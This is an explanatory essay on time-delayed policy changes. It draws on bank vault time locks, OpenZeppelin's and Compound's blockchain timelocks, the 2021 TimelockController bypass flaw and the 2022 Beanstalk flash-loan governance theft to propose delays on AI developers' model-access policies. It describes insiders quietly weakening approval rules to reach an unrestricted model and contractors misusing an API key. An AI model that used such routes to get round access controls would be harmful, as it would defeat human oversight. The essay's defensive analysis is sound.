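# Time-Delayed Activation of Security Policy Changes: Blockchain Timelocks and AI Developers

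## What a delayed policy change is and what problem it addresses

A timelock holds an approved change to a system's rules for a fixed time, where others can see it, before it can take effect. Blockchain projects have used timelocks for years to slow down changes to the programs that hold their users' money. AI developers have a similar problem with the rules about who may use their most capable models, and timelocks might help them too.

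Suppose a developer keeps an unrestricted version of its best model, without the training and filters that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. The developer sensibly requires two people to approve each request to use it, so an employee with a bad purpose has to find an accomplice or fool a colleague. But the rule is stored in a configuration file that somebody has to be able to edit. An engineer with that power can change "two" to "one" at 2:00 in the morning, approve their own request at 2:01, and have the model running before anyone else is awake. Everything they do after the edit complies with the edited rule. The logs may record the edit, but a colleague may not read them until after the weekend, when it is too late to stop the engineer.

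The access policy is the set of rules for who may use, change or copy a system, and under what conditions. A policy change is an edit to those rules, as opposed to a single use of access under them. The 2:00 edit is a policy change, while the 2:01 request is a use of access, and the two-person rule covers only the request. The company could, and probably should, require two people for edits as well. But two colluding colleagues, or a manager and a subordinate who approves everything, could still make the change and exploit it within minutes.

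With a seven-day timelock on the access policy, the edit gets whatever approval the company requires and then goes onto a list that others can read, with its exact text and the date it will take effect. The old rule stays in force for those seven days, so a request for the unrestricted model still needs two approvers. After that, one approver is enough, unless somebody has cancelled the change.

Some AI developers have two-person rules of this kind. In its May 2025 report on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed two-party authorization and change management among the measures protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab that requires several people to approve access to especially sensitive assets, but whose security is not designed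 to resist sophisticated insiders. This gap seems to be common. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that their current defences cannot stop such insiders. A person who can edit the access policy is about as well placed as an insider can be, which is one reason delayed policy changes come up in discussions of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI systems to seize power.

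Plenty of improper access involves no policy change, and a timelock can't prevent it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for calling a model, and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They changed no policy, so a timelock would have had nothing to delay. However, the path stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, which suggests that a quiet edit to a configuration file might not be noticed within an hour.

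### Notice, prevention and deterrence

A delay can give notice of a change, allow people to stop it before it does harm, and deter people who expect to be seen. These effects have different requirements, so a delay may well achieve one without the others.

Notice only requires that the right people learn of the change while the old rule still protects them. They can benefit even if they have no power over the outcome. OpenZeppelin's *Protect Your Users With Smart Contract Timelocks*, a 2021 workshop from a company that supplies code and tools to blockchain projects, lists giving investors time to withdraw their money as one reason for a timelock. Staff at an AI developer could ask questions, refuse to help, or contact a regulator. These actions are worth more before the change than after it when the damage is irreversible, as it is when a model has been copied and nobody can recall it. Madhwal,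 Lebedev and colleagues (2026) make the same point about blockchain projects in *Systematizing DAO Governance*: the gap between approval and effect matters most for actions that are hard to reverse, such as upgrades and transfers of funds.

To stop a change, someone has to understand what it would do, and someone with the authority to cancel it has to act before the delay ends. Madhwal and colleagues state that a timelock alone does not prevent an unsafe action from eventually taking effect, and they treat the delay and the power to intervene as complements. If a company adopted a seven-day wait but gave nobody the power to cancel, people could see a change coming but could not stop it.

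Deterrence happens earlier, while the engineer is still considering the edit. If they expect colleagues to read the list, they may never submit the change. In principle, this works even when nobody reads the list, as long as the engineer believes somebody does, but insiders are the most likely to find out that nobody does. Deterrence is also the hardest of these effects to measure, because there is no record of changes that people decided not to submit.

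A delay postpones a change without judging it. A disastrous edit and a corrected spelling mistake wait the same seven days, and both take effect if nobody acts. A delay therefore differs from an approval rule, which determines whether a change may go ahead, and from a veto, which lets a particular person or body block one. OpenZeppelin says a timelock "simply broadcasts the action prior to its execution", and a malicious proposal that no one monitors will still go through at the end of the wait.

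### The bank vault time lock

Banks faced a version of this problem in the nineteenth century. A good combination lock was hard to pick, so robbers broke into the cashier's home at night and forced him to reveal the combination. James Sargent, an American lockmaker, worked on two solutions. One was a door that took two people to open. In his 1868 patent application, which the Hagley Museum quotes alongside his patent model, Sargent explained that burglars sometimes forced "the single holder of the combination" to open the vault, and that with two locks and two key holders, the bolts would not move until both people came together.

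Sargent's other answer was the time lock, which keeps a safe shut for a set period, such as Friday evening to Monday morning, even if someone has the key or the combination. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, whose co-author John Erroll was curator of a lock collection in New York, dates the first time locks to 1831 or earlier. Bankers were slow to buy a device that shut them out of their own vaults until robbers kidnapped several bank managers in the late 1860s. Sargent's firm went on to sell thousands.

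A robbery in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, in May 1875 shows how a time lock can protect a bank even when robbers coerce the cashier. The Berkshire Edge's *The perilous lives of Great Barrington's 49th Regiment volunteers* draws on a letter that the cashier, Frederick Deland, wrote within days. The bank had fitted its time lock on a Tuesday. That Friday night, masked men broke into the Deland family home, seized the household and demanded the bank keys. Deland told them about the new lock, but they marched him to the bank anyway. He opened the combination lock, but the bolts would not move. The leader tried the lock himself, gave up and conceded that it was "a pretty good thing". The gang left with some bonds from a desk.

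The new lock kept the bank's money safe that night, but it did not deter the robbers, who had not read the local newspaper's description of it. Deland's family spent the night at the mercy of armed men, and Deland complained to his uncle that the suffering fell "on the wrong parties". The lock could have spared the family only if the robbers had already known about it. Banks seem to have understood this, since they advertised their time locks prominently, according to *Short-lived time lock companies*, a collector's history of the trade.

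Eight months later and some forty miles away, robbers took more than a million dollars in cash and securities from the Northampton National Bank. The case closely resembles the AI developer's edit from two approvers to one. Moffett reports in *True Detective Stories*, drawn from the archives of the Pinkerton detective agency, that the cashier, John Whittelsey, originally knew only half of the vault combination and a clerk knew the other half. A safe expert whom the bank trusted, but who was working for the robbers, persuaded the directors to give Whittelsey all of it. The robbers tortured Whittelsey for three hours until he gave them the numbers, and they emptied the vault before morning.

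A delay on that decision would almost certainly not have helped by itself. Mass Moments' *Northampton Bank Receives Ransom Note*, which names the expert as William Edson and describes him settling the matter with the bank's manager, places the change during a visit that began on November 22, 1875. The robbery came about nine weeks later, so a week's wait would not have hindered the gang. A delay would have mattered only if it had brought the change to the attention of someone with a reason to object. The bank's officers had no such reason because they believed their expert. The depositors did, because much of the stolen property was theirs and some of them lost everything they had, but presumably nobody thought to ask them.

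The two cases also hint at a limit of deterrence, because a visible safeguard may send attackers to targets that lack it. The Berkshire Edge names "Red" Leary as the purported leader at Great Barrington, and Moffett lists the same Leary in the Northampton gang. If both are right, a robber who had encountered a time lock in May was part of a gang that in January chose a vault that would open at four in the morning. One man's career is thin evidence, however.

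The vault lock delays the opening of a door, whereas a policy timelock delays a change to the rules. The vault lock's wait ends on a working morning, when staff in the building and people in the street can see who opens the door. A policy timelock doesn't ensure that anyone is watching, so someone has to read the list of pending changes. In *Newbury and Others v. Fowler* (1886), a federal judge, Blodgett, described a weakness in the vault lock. An explosion or heavy blows against the safe door could break the delicate clockwork, which would then run down and release the bolts. A burglar who had obtained the combination "by treachery or compulsion" could then open the door.

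### Blockchain projects as a record

A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers keep synchronized, adding entries in timed batches that no single participant can later alter. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It runs as written whenever someone calls it, and it can hold money. Smart contracts now do much of what banks and exchanges do, such as lending and trading. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) estimate that these programs hold more than $150 billion.

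Many smart contracts have an owner, an account with special powers over the program. OpenZeppelin gives the example of a founder who creates more of a project's tokens than agreed, which makes the founder rich and everyone else's tokens worth less. The remedy is to make the timelock the owner, so that the founder can only propose an action and wait. Blockchain timelocks therefore often delay payments and other privileged actions as well as rule changes. For the role of proposer, OpenZeppelin recommends a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign, for example two of five. Projects commonly use a multisig this way, and it is the counterpart of Sargent's two-person door.

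Other projects replace the owner with a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, whose members vote on changes to blockchain programs and funds. Voting power usually comes from governance tokens, which people can buy and sell and which carry votes in proportion to the number held. A proposal is a specific change or payment that a member puts to the vote, and in many DAOs the software carries out a successful proposal with no further human decision. As Pahari and colleagues point out, anyone can buy the tokens anonymously, so a stranger with enough money can acquire the power to change the rules. Someone did this at a project called Synthetify and, without needing a bug, passed a proposal that moved the project's treasury to themselves. The Beanstalk theft of 2022 also happened through a vote.

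These projects are useful to study for anyone considering delays elsewhere, largely because so little about them is secret. Their rules are public code. Pahari and colleagues could compare the governance contracts of 48 DAOs because the projects publish them on Etherscan, a website that also checks that the published code matches the running program. Attackers have a strong incentive to look for flaws because a successful attack brings them money immediately. Each proposal, vote and transfer is timestamped, so an investigator can often determine exactly how long a dangerous change was visible before it took effect. No AI developer publishes comparable information about edits to its access policy.

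DAOs also resemble companies more than the word "decentralized" suggests. Among 52 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues measured in October 2026, the largest delegate (someone who votes on behalf of other token holders) controlled a median of about 42% of the delegated voting power. Half of the 48 DAOs in the Pahari and colleagues study hold their votes outside the blockchain and rely on a trusted party to carry out the result. In these projects, a few people with the right keys decide whether the approved change or a different one takes effect, much as administrators do in a company.

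## How a blockchain timelock works, step by step

TimelockController is a timelock that OpenZeppelin added to its free library of smart contracts in November 2020. Its code is short, and one example covers most of it. Suppose a project has issued a token. The token's contract has a "mint" function that creates new tokens, and only the contract's owner can call it. The project's team acts through a multisig that needs two signatures. The team wants to mint a million tokens to pay a contractor, and it has promised token holders 48 hours' notice of any such step.

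### Why the timelock must own the contract

The team first has to transfer ownership of the token contract to the timelock, or two signers could still mint without waiting. The token contract then accepts mint instructions only from the timelock's address. OpenZeppelin's workshop includes a test of this step, which calls mint from the old owner's account and checks that it produces an error.

The same goes for everything else the project wants to protect. The *Timelock Controller* documentation for a recent version of OpenZeppelin's contracts explains that the timelock carries out transactions itself, so it should hold the funds, the ownership and any special permissions. If the treasury stays in the multisig, the team can still spend it without notice.

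A protected contract must also check that each instruction came through the right timelock. In the version for the Sui blockchain, developers who use certain basic functions must write this check themselves, and OpenZeppelin warns that forgetting it "silently disables the delay". Presumably an attacker could then set up a second timelock with no delay and send the instruction through that one.

### Who can propose, cancel and execute

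TimelockController has four roles. A proposer adds changes to the queue, the visible list of approved changes waiting for their delay to end. A canceller removes changes from the queue, an executor triggers them after the delay, and an administrator decides who holds the other roles. The team's multisig would normally be the proposer and, by default, also a canceller.

Proposers have most of the power, because an executor can only trigger what a proposer has queued. Letting anyone execute is therefore fairly safe. Hyperlane's *govern with timelocks*, a guide for developers, calls this "usually desirable", since an approved change then doesn't depend on the proposer coming back online. Open execution also saves the multisig's members from signing a second time. But according to OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, the reference for an older version, a timelock without at least one proposer and one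 executor is locked, and the contracts it owns would then have no working owner.

Extra proposers can also cause what OpenZeppelin calls a "proposer fight", in which proposers cancel changes they dislike, including their own removal from the role. In a DAO, the proposer is usually the contract that counts the votes. OpenZeppelin calls it "very risky" to add anyone else, because an additional proposer can queue changes that nobody voted on and an additional canceller can block changes that the voters approved. However, a DAO that wants a veto holder has to add such a canceller.

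The safest administrator is the timelock itself, because role changes then have to go through the queue. Whoever sets up the timelock may hold the administrator role temporarily while configuring it, and OpenZeppelin's *How to manage roles of a TimelockController* advises them to give it up promptly. According to a comment in OpenZeppelin's version 4.9 code, this outside administrator can change roles without any delay. The administrator could not mint tokens early, because the minimum wait applies to every proposer, but could remove every canceller on Tuesday night so that nobody could stop a mint due on Wednesday.

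### From Monday to Wednesday

At 09:00 on Monday, two team members sign and the multisig schedules the mint. The contract checks that the caller is a proposer, that the same change is not already on record, and that the requested wait is at least the minimum, which is 48 hours in this example. It then stores the time the change becomes ready, 09:00 on Wednesday, and writes the full contents of the change to the blockchain's public log. In OpenZeppelin's terms, the change has moved from "Unset" to "Waiting".

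At 09:00 on Wednesday the change automatically becomes "Ready", but the new tokens do not exist yet. The mint runs only when an executor sends the instruction, which could be a second or a month later, so the 48 hours are a minimum. After the mint has run, its state is "Done" and nobody can run it again.

A canceller can stop the change at any point before that, even after it is ready. Cancelling returns the change to "Unset", so a proposer can schedule it again, which restarts the 48 hours. Pahari and colleagues count nine late cancellations at the lending project Aave, all of proposals that had already passed.

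### How the hash fixes the contents

People who read the queue on Monday need to know that the change they read is the one that will run on Wednesday. TimelockController ensures this with a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always produce the same code, and even a tiny alteration produces a different one. The contract computes an identifier for each change from its contents:

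identifier = hash(target, value, data, predecessor, salt)

The target is the address of the contract that will receive the instruction, here the token contract. The value is the amount of money to send with it, usually zero. The data contain the instruction, here to mint a million tokens to the contractor's account. Together they form the payload, which is exactly what will run when the change takes effect.

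The other two items are the predecessor and the salt. The predecessor, if there is one, is another change that has to finish first. The salt is an arbitrary number that lets a proposer repeat a change. If the team reused the old salt to pay the same contractor another million tokens next month, the second payment would have the same identifier as the first, and the contract would reject it as a duplicate.

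The contract stores only the identifier and the ready time. On Wednesday the executor has to supply all five items again, and the contract recomputes the hash. If the executor has changed one million to ten million, or replaced the contractor's account with their own, the hash produces a different identifier with no ready time, and the contract rejects the call. A stranger can therefore safely be the executor. The hash covers only the instruction, not the code at the target address, which somebody may be able to replace after reviewers have read it.

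### Why the delay protects itself

The minimum delay can also be changed, so it could have the same weakness as the AI developer's two-person rule. If a team could change the delay at will, it could set it to zero and then mint without waiting. TimelockController prevents this by accepting a new minimum delay only from its own address. The timelock is supposed to make calls only when it carries out a queued change, so anyone who wants to shorten the delay has to queue that change and wait out the current delay.

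Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday the proposer queues both the mint and a cut in the minimum delay from 48 hours to zero. The proposer also wants to move the project's treasury to a private account. The table shows what happens if an executor carries out the cut as soon as it is ready.

| Change | Enters the queue | Can take effect from |
|---|---|---|
| Mint a million tokens | Monday 09:00 | Wednesday 09:00 |
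| Cut the delay to zero | Monday 09:00 | Wednesday 09:00 |
| Move the treasury, queued before the cut takes effect | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| Move the treasury, queued after the cut takes effect | Wednesday 09:01 | Wednesday 09:01 |

The cut does not speed up the mint, because the two wait at the same time and become ready together. It also does not speed up a transfer already in the queue. The contract sets each ready time when the change is scheduled, and a new minimum applies only to changes scheduled later, so Tuesday's transfer still becomes ready on Thursday.

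That protects people less than it seems to, because at 09:01 on Wednesday the proposer can queue the same transfer again with a different salt and carry it out immediately. Users who saw Tuesday's entry and planned to withdraw their money on Wednesday evening would be too late. If the proposer had waited until Wednesday to queue the transfer, users would have had no notice.

Cutting the minimum delay to zero is the last change guaranteed to come with any warning. Anyone who lets it through is in effect accepting every later change without seeing it first, even though the cut looks harmless because it moves no money. TimelockController permits this because its code sets no lower limit on the minimum delay.

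### Compound's limits

Compound is a lending project whose Timelock contract predates OpenZeppelin's. Until 2019, Compound's administrators could change its contracts instantly. OpenZeppelin (2019) audited the Timelock and described a switch from "instant, forced" upgrades to "time-delayed, opt-out" ones that give users at least two days to leave before a change takes effect.

The two days are a fixed lower limit. *timelock* (ryanmmmmm, 2021), a nearly unchanged copy of the code on GitHub, sets the minimum delay at 2 days and the maximum at 30, and allows a further 14 days to carry out a change once it is ready. As in TimelockController, only the timelock itself can alter the delay. If someone queued a cut to zero at 09:00 on Monday, the contract would accept it, because it doesn't inspect what it queues. The attempt to carry it out on Wednesday would fail, because the function that sets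 the delay rejects anything under two days. A project that used this code with a seven-day delay could still cut it to two days after a week's notice.

The delay has an upper limit because any change to it must first wait out the current delay. OpenZeppelin pointed out in its audit that a badly formed instruction could accidentally set an enormous delay and make the timelock unusable. If somebody entered 200 years instead of two days, the correction would have to wait 200 years. Compound added the 30-day maximum in response.

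Under the 14-day window, a change that became ready at 09:00 on a Wednesday would expire at 09:00 two weeks later, and Compound would have to approve it again. In version 4.9 of TimelockController, a change stays ready until somebody executes or cancels it. A team could queue the mint in January, decide against it and forget to cancel. If anyone may execute changes, the contractor could then trigger the payment in November. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference*, which documents the newer version for Sui, describes an expiry time that the contract sets when it schedules a change.

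Compound's Timelock also divides roles more simply. A single administrator, the contract that counts the votes, queues, cancels and executes transactions. cursedid0l points out in *compound v2 proposal execution and timelock* that keeping the timelock separate from the voting contract let Compound replace the voting contract without replacing the timelock. Compound only had to change the entry naming the timelock's administrator.

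The timelock is the last stage of a longer process. Compound's documentation describes a two-day review period after someone makes a proposal, then three days of voting, then the two-day timelock, so any change takes at least a week. After voting closes, any user can call the function that queues the approved proposal, and the timelock starts only when someone does.

### The 2021 vulnerability

On August 21, 2021, OpenZeppelin learned of a flaw that let an attacker bypass TimelockController's delay completely. A researcher known as Zb3 had reported it through Immunefi, a platform that arranges rewards for people who find security flaws. GitHub Advisory Database's *TimelockController vulnerability in OpenZeppelin Contracts* (2021) rates the flaw 10.0 for severity, the highest possible score.

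The flaw was in the function that runs a batch, a group of calls that succeed or fail together. The function made all the calls first and only then checked whether the batch was ready. If it was not, the blockchain undid every call, so the order seemed harmless. But the calls could change the result of the check. As OpenZeppelin explained in its post-mortem, an executor could run a batch that nobody had scheduled, containing instructions to:

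1. set the minimum delay to zero;
2. make an account under the attacker's control a proposer;
3. use that account to schedule this same batch, with no wait.

By the time the contract checked, the batch was queued and ready, so the check passed. The same batch could make the attacker an administrator and remove everyone else from their roles, giving the attacker everything the timelock owned. This all happened in one transaction, so anyone watching the queue would have seen nothing beforehand.

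The rule that protects the delay did not stop this attack because it only checks that the instruction to change the delay comes from the timelock's own address, which it did. That check is enough only if every call the timelock makes has first waited out the delay, and here the timelock made a call that had not.

With help from two other firms, OpenZeppelin found 316 copies of the contract in use on five blockchains and sorted them by who could exploit the flaw. Nine let anyone execute, so anyone could have taken them over. Another 38 had an executor that was not also a proposer. OpenZeppelin treated such accounts as untrusted because projects tend to guard them less closely, and anyone who stole the key to one could have seized the timelock. In another 33, all the executors were trusted, but any one of them could have removed the others.

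OpenZeppelin rated the remaining 236 as low risk because a single account was both proposer and executor. That rating describes the risk to the projects' owners, but a timelock is also supposed to protect users from the owners. The owners of these 236 projects could have used the flaw to skip the delay they had promised. The post-mortem acknowledges that communities could no longer trust this version to protect them.

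OpenZeppelin found no money at risk in the nine most exposed copies and no sign that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. In the only known use, the team behind an exposed project used the flaw to immediately remove the public's right to execute. Queuing that change, as the proper procedure required, would have left the flaw open during the wait.

The fix added a readiness check before the first call. The later check had to stay, because without it an executor could have run a batch more than once. OpenZeppelin released the fix on August 26, two days after privately warning the projects it could identify. It had identified only 20 projects behind the 47 most exposed copies. The release did not repair copies already in use, so the instructions in the GitHub Advisory Database entry were to replace them and move all assets, ownership and roles to the new version. Before migrating, projects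 could protect themselves from outsiders by removing untrusted executors.

The flaw had been in the library for about nine months, even though OpenZeppelin required a second person to review every change and its automated tests ran every line of TimelockController. Immunefi's *OpenZeppelin Reentrancy Bugfix Review* describes the flaw as the only critical vulnerability OpenZeppelin knew of in the library's history. A company that wrote its own timelock and kept the code private would probably have fewer people looking for such mistakes, and no outsiders seeking a reward like the $25,000 that OpenZeppelin paid Zb3.

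### How common delays are

Many large projects have no execution delay, which is the wait between a change's approval and its taking effect. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied in their July 2026 paper, 24 vote on the blockchain itself. Nine of those had no execution delay, and the other 15 had delays of one to three days, the range that OpenZeppelin called typical in a 2021 workshop.

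The sample dates from May 2024, so some of these projects may have changed their rules since. It consists of the active Ethereum DAOs with the largest treasuries, and smaller projects may differ.

In the 24 DAOs that vote outside the blockchain, the trusted party is usually a multisig, and in all but two of them it confirms the result and carries out the change in a single transaction. The trusted party can wait or refuse to act, but this arrangement does not in itself guarantee users any time between confirmation and execution.

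Users of a DAO with no execution delay still get some warning, because they can see a proposal during voting, but they may not know until the last minute whether it will pass. In a July 2024 vote at Compound, which Pahari and colleagues describe as an attack, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the final 34 minutes, and the proposal narrowly passed. Anyone checking the count an hour before the close would have expected it to fail, as two similar proposals already had. Without an execution delay, the change could have taken effect as soon as voting ended.

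Some DAOs also have a voting delay, a wait between a proposal and the start of voting on it, like Compound's two-day review. The delay gives members time to organize for or against the proposal. If it is very short, an attacker can buy tokens and make a proposal almost simultaneously, before other members can react. In the same sample, 11 DAOs had a voting delay of one to seven days and eight had none.

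## The Beanstalk theft of 2022: a delay in the wrong place

Beanstalk's rules included a one-day delay when an attacker emptied it on April 17, 2022, but the delay came before approval and did not prevent the theft. Once a proposal had enough votes, it could take effect immediately.

Beanstalk is a project on the Ethereum blockchain that issues a stablecoin called Bean, a token designed to keep a steady price of one dollar. Users who deposited money in a fund called the Silo received votes, called Stalk, in proportion to the value of their deposit. The Silo accepted Beans and pool tokens, which are shares in a trading pool that holds Beans and other currencies.

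Anyone with 0.1% of the votes could propose a change. Voting normally stayed open for about a week. If a majority had backed the proposal by then, anyone could call a function named commit to carry it out. For urgent changes, a second function, emergencyCommit, carried out a proposal after only 24 hours if two-thirds of all votes supported it.

### The attack in order

Team Loan Rangers' *The Beanstalk $BEAN exploit* (2023), a student presentation at Georgia Tech, describes how the attacker prepared. On April 16 the attacker bought 212,858 Beans for 73 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and deposited them in the Silo. That gave the attacker enough votes to submit two proposals, BIP-18 and BIP-19. BIP-19 would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. BIP-18 would transfer the Silo's assets to the attacker, but nobody could see that because it pointed to an address where the attacker had not yet put any code.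 The attacker had also named the donation's code "InitBip18", which made the two proposals easy to confuse.

The developers noticed the proposals but took no action. At a Beanstalk town hall after the theft, they said these were the first proposals on the blockchain they had not known about in advance, and that they had found them strange. But the code for the donation was readable on Etherscan, and it looked to them as if somebody had submitted the same donation twice.

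A little over 24 hours later, the attacker took out a flash loan, which a borrower receives and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay the loan, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the loan itself. The lender therefore needs no collateral, and someone with little money can borrow a billion dollars for an instant. Hoang and Nguyen point out in *How To Stole An Election* that a failed attempt costs the borrower only a small transaction fee.

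rekt.news' *Beanstalk* reproduces a 20-step account of the transaction by PeckShield, a blockchain security company. In outline, the attacker:

1. borrowed $1 billion in stablecoins from the lending project Aave, and smaller sums from two exchanges;
2. exchanged the money for pool tokens and deposited them in the Silo, which produced about 79% of all votes;
3. voted for BIP-18 and called emergencyCommit;
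4. received the Silo's assets, as BIP-18 instructed;
5. exchanged the pool tokens back and repaid the lenders;
6. sent $250,000 to Ukraine and converted most of the rest to ether.

The missing code for BIP-18 appeared on the blockchain during this same transaction, according to Team Loan Rangers.

The attacker could repay the loan only because the vote had succeeded. The attacker had deposited nearly all of the borrowed money in the Silo, and BIP-18 withdrew it along with everyone else's. Of the roughly 875 million tokens the attacker took from the larger pool's deposits, about 795 million were the attacker's own, deposited moments earlier. The attacker could pay Aave's loan fee of about $900,000 from the proceeds.

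### The four conditions

A blockchain security analyst, gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, reproduces the code of emergencyCommit, which checked four conditions. The attacker met all of them.

| Condition | How the attacker met it |
|---|---|
| Somebody had submitted the proposal, and nobody had carried it out | The attacker submitted BIP-18 on April 16 |
| At least 24 hours had passed since then | The attacker waited slightly longer than that |
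| Voting was still open | About six days of voting remained |
| At least two-thirds of all votes supported the proposal | The borrowed deposit produced about 79% |

The third condition prevented anyone from using the shortcut after voting had closed, but it also meant that a deposit made in the same second the shortcut was used could still count. The ordinary commit function, by contrast, worked only after voting had closed.

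The fourth condition had no protection against borrowed votes. Stephens, who runs a security company, explains in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* that the function counted each side's votes from whatever the Silo held at that instant, so a deposit made seconds earlier counted as much as one made several months earlier. The function relied on the mistaken assumption that whoever holds two-thirds of the votes at a given moment has a lasting interest in the project, but Stephens finds no error in how it was written.

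### What the attacker took and what users lost

Published figures for the theft range from $76 million to $182 million, mostly because some include Beans and others do not. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's statement two days after the theft, puts the loss of user assets, excluding the project's own tokens, at about $77 million. The quantities in CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* give the same total. After repaying the lenders, the attacker had about $44 million in dollar stablecoins and 10,883 ether worth about $33 million.

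The $182 million figure also includes Beans valued at their price before the attack, which adds about $105 million. Most of that value disappeared without anybody receiving it, because the Bean lost about 90% of its price once the money backing it was gone. The attacker still held 36 million Beans, which CertiK valued at about $7 million after the attack, and the developers later destroyed them.

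The attacker ended up with 24,830 ether, worth about $76 million. The donation and the cost of trading into ether probably explain most of the difference from $77 million. Stephens puts the attacker's gain at about $80 million, which was also the developers' rough estimate on the day of the theft.

Users did not get this money back from the attacker, at least in the first year. The attacker sent the ether through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from. The developers offered a reward of 10% for returning the other 90%, according to *Beanstalk Farms Lost $182 Million Due To The Governance Mechanism* (2022). A year later, ipoandchill and sync asked members in *BSP-11* to fund an investigation that might recover some of the money, and the members agreed to pay $42,000.

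### Delay before approval and delay after it

People could see for a full day that somebody had proposed BIP-18, but they could not see its payload or the votes that would pass it. The code was not on the blockchain yet, and the attacker had not borrowed the votes yet. Both appeared in the transaction that emptied the Silo. Until then, even a user who checked Beanstalk every minute that Sunday morning would have seen only an odd proposal with very little support.

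During a delay before approval, people don't know whether a proposal will pass, so anyone who wants to leave has to act on suspicion. Most proposals fail or are harmless, and people who left every time a strange one appeared would be leaving constantly. An execution delay starts once the result is known, which gives people a definite change to respond to and forces an attacker to reveal their votes before gaining anything from them.

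In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) distinguish the voting delay, which ends when the contract records each member's voting power, from the timelock after the vote. Beanstalk's 24-hour delay was neither. Voting was already open, members' voting power was not yet fixed, and there was no delay between the vote's result and its taking effect.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with its access policy. Suppose an edit has to sit in a review system for a day, after which the software applies it as soon as it has two approvals. Colleagues who notice the edit during that day reasonably assume that nobody will approve it. If two managers approve it at 2:00 on the second night, the rule changes immediately. The delay would be more useful after the second approval, when colleagues could see that the change was going to happen and still have time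 to object.

### Four alternatives

Several rule changes could have protected Beanstalk, but they differ in which attackers they would have stopped. The table shows the effect of each change if Beanstalk's other rules had stayed the same.

| Alternative | Could the attacker repay the flash loan? | Could users leave in time? | Could anyone cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ordinary seven-day vote | No | Yes, but before knowing the result | The developers, during the week |
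| A day's wait after approval | No, because the deposit was locked | Only if the Silo released deposits within a day | The developers, knowing the result |
| Votes counted at an earlier date | Yes, but the loan would bring no votes | They would not need to | Nobody would need to |
| A veto holder | Yes | No | Yes, but only before the votes appeared |

The developers appear under "cancel" because they still had an owner's powers over the contract. After the theft, they used those powers to pause Beanstalk and remove its voting functions, and presumably they could have done the same a day earlier.

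In an ordinary vote, without emergencyCommit, the attacker would have had to deposit the borrowed money before voting closed and carry out the proposal afterwards. A flash loan can't last that long, so gmhacker.eth concludes that the ordinary function was not vulnerable to flash loans. But an attacker who didn't need a flash loan could have deposited money in the last minutes of the week and called commit as soon as voting closed. Users would have had seven days to read the proposal but no time to respond to the result.

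Both gmhacker.eth and rekt.news emphasize that Beanstalk had no delay between vote and execution. Even a few seconds' delay would have stopped this attack, because the attacker had to get the borrowed money out of the Silo before the transaction ended. But that depends on how the Silo handled withdrawals. *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, published by Blockworks, quotes a post-mortem by Omniscia, which had audited Beanstalk's code, saying that the attacker used the proposal to retrieve "locked funds". If a project lets voters withdraw immediately and does not check their votes again, even a day's delay after approval would not prevent a similar attack. A borrower could deposit, approve the proposal, withdraw and repay the loan within one transaction, then return the next day to carry out the change.

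So the full 24 hours would have helped mainly by giving people time to respond. An attacker who could afford to leave several hundred million dollars in the Silo overnight would still have won the vote. But users would then have had a day to see an approved proposal, an enormous new depositor and an address with no code, a much clearer warning than the one they got. However, a lock that stops an attacker from withdrawing a deposit may also stop everyone else from withdrawing theirs.

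Stephens recommends counting votes from a snapshot of everyone's voting power, taken at or shortly before the start of voting. The attacker's loan began and ended on April 17, so it would have added no votes to a snapshot from April 16. Beanstalk already used snapshots for some decisions. According to Hoang and Nguyen, its first improvement proposal required budget votes to count each member's Stalk at the time of submission.

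A snapshot is the most direct remedy for flash loans, but it doesn't stop someone who buys votes before the count. The November 2023 attack on Indexed Finance shows both the protection and its limit. Feichtinger and colleagues report that members had proposed to make the project's remaining tokens permanently inaccessible so that nobody could steal them. An attacker then bought a majority of the votes. The attacker couldn't use the new tokens against the members' proposal, because voting on it had already begun, but could use them to support a later proposal to take control. The project eventually paid about $10,000 to have that proposal withdrawn. Another drawback of snapshots, noted in *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025), is that they exclude anyone who joins after the count.

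A veto holder would have had 24 hours to cancel BIP-18, but during that time the proposal looked like a clumsy donation. Once it had enough votes, there was no time left to cancel it. Beanstalk's developers were in roughly this position. They could intervene and they looked at the proposals, but they believed the voting system was secure. A stricter veto holder might have stopped BIP-18 by rejecting any proposal without readable code, but that would have required a rule or a suspicious temperament, since the vote count gave no cause for alarm.

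Beanstalk had people who could intervene but no delay after approval in which to do it. Compound had the opposite problem after its last-minute vote of July 2024. Its timelock gave people two days to respond, but Pahari and colleagues report that nobody had the power to veto the proposal. Members had to negotiate a compromise under which the proposal would be cancelled, and a later proposal sought to add a veto holder.

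### Warnings before the attack

Users had raised this danger at least twice, according to The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million*. On February 12, during a discussion about letting the Silo accept more kinds of token, the user Mr Mochi wrote that the rules did not seem to account for flash loan attacks on voting, and asked whether Beanstalk would have an emergency body that could block attacks. A developer account replied that such manipulation was "not a concern in any capacity until Stalk is liquid", meaning until people could trade their votes.

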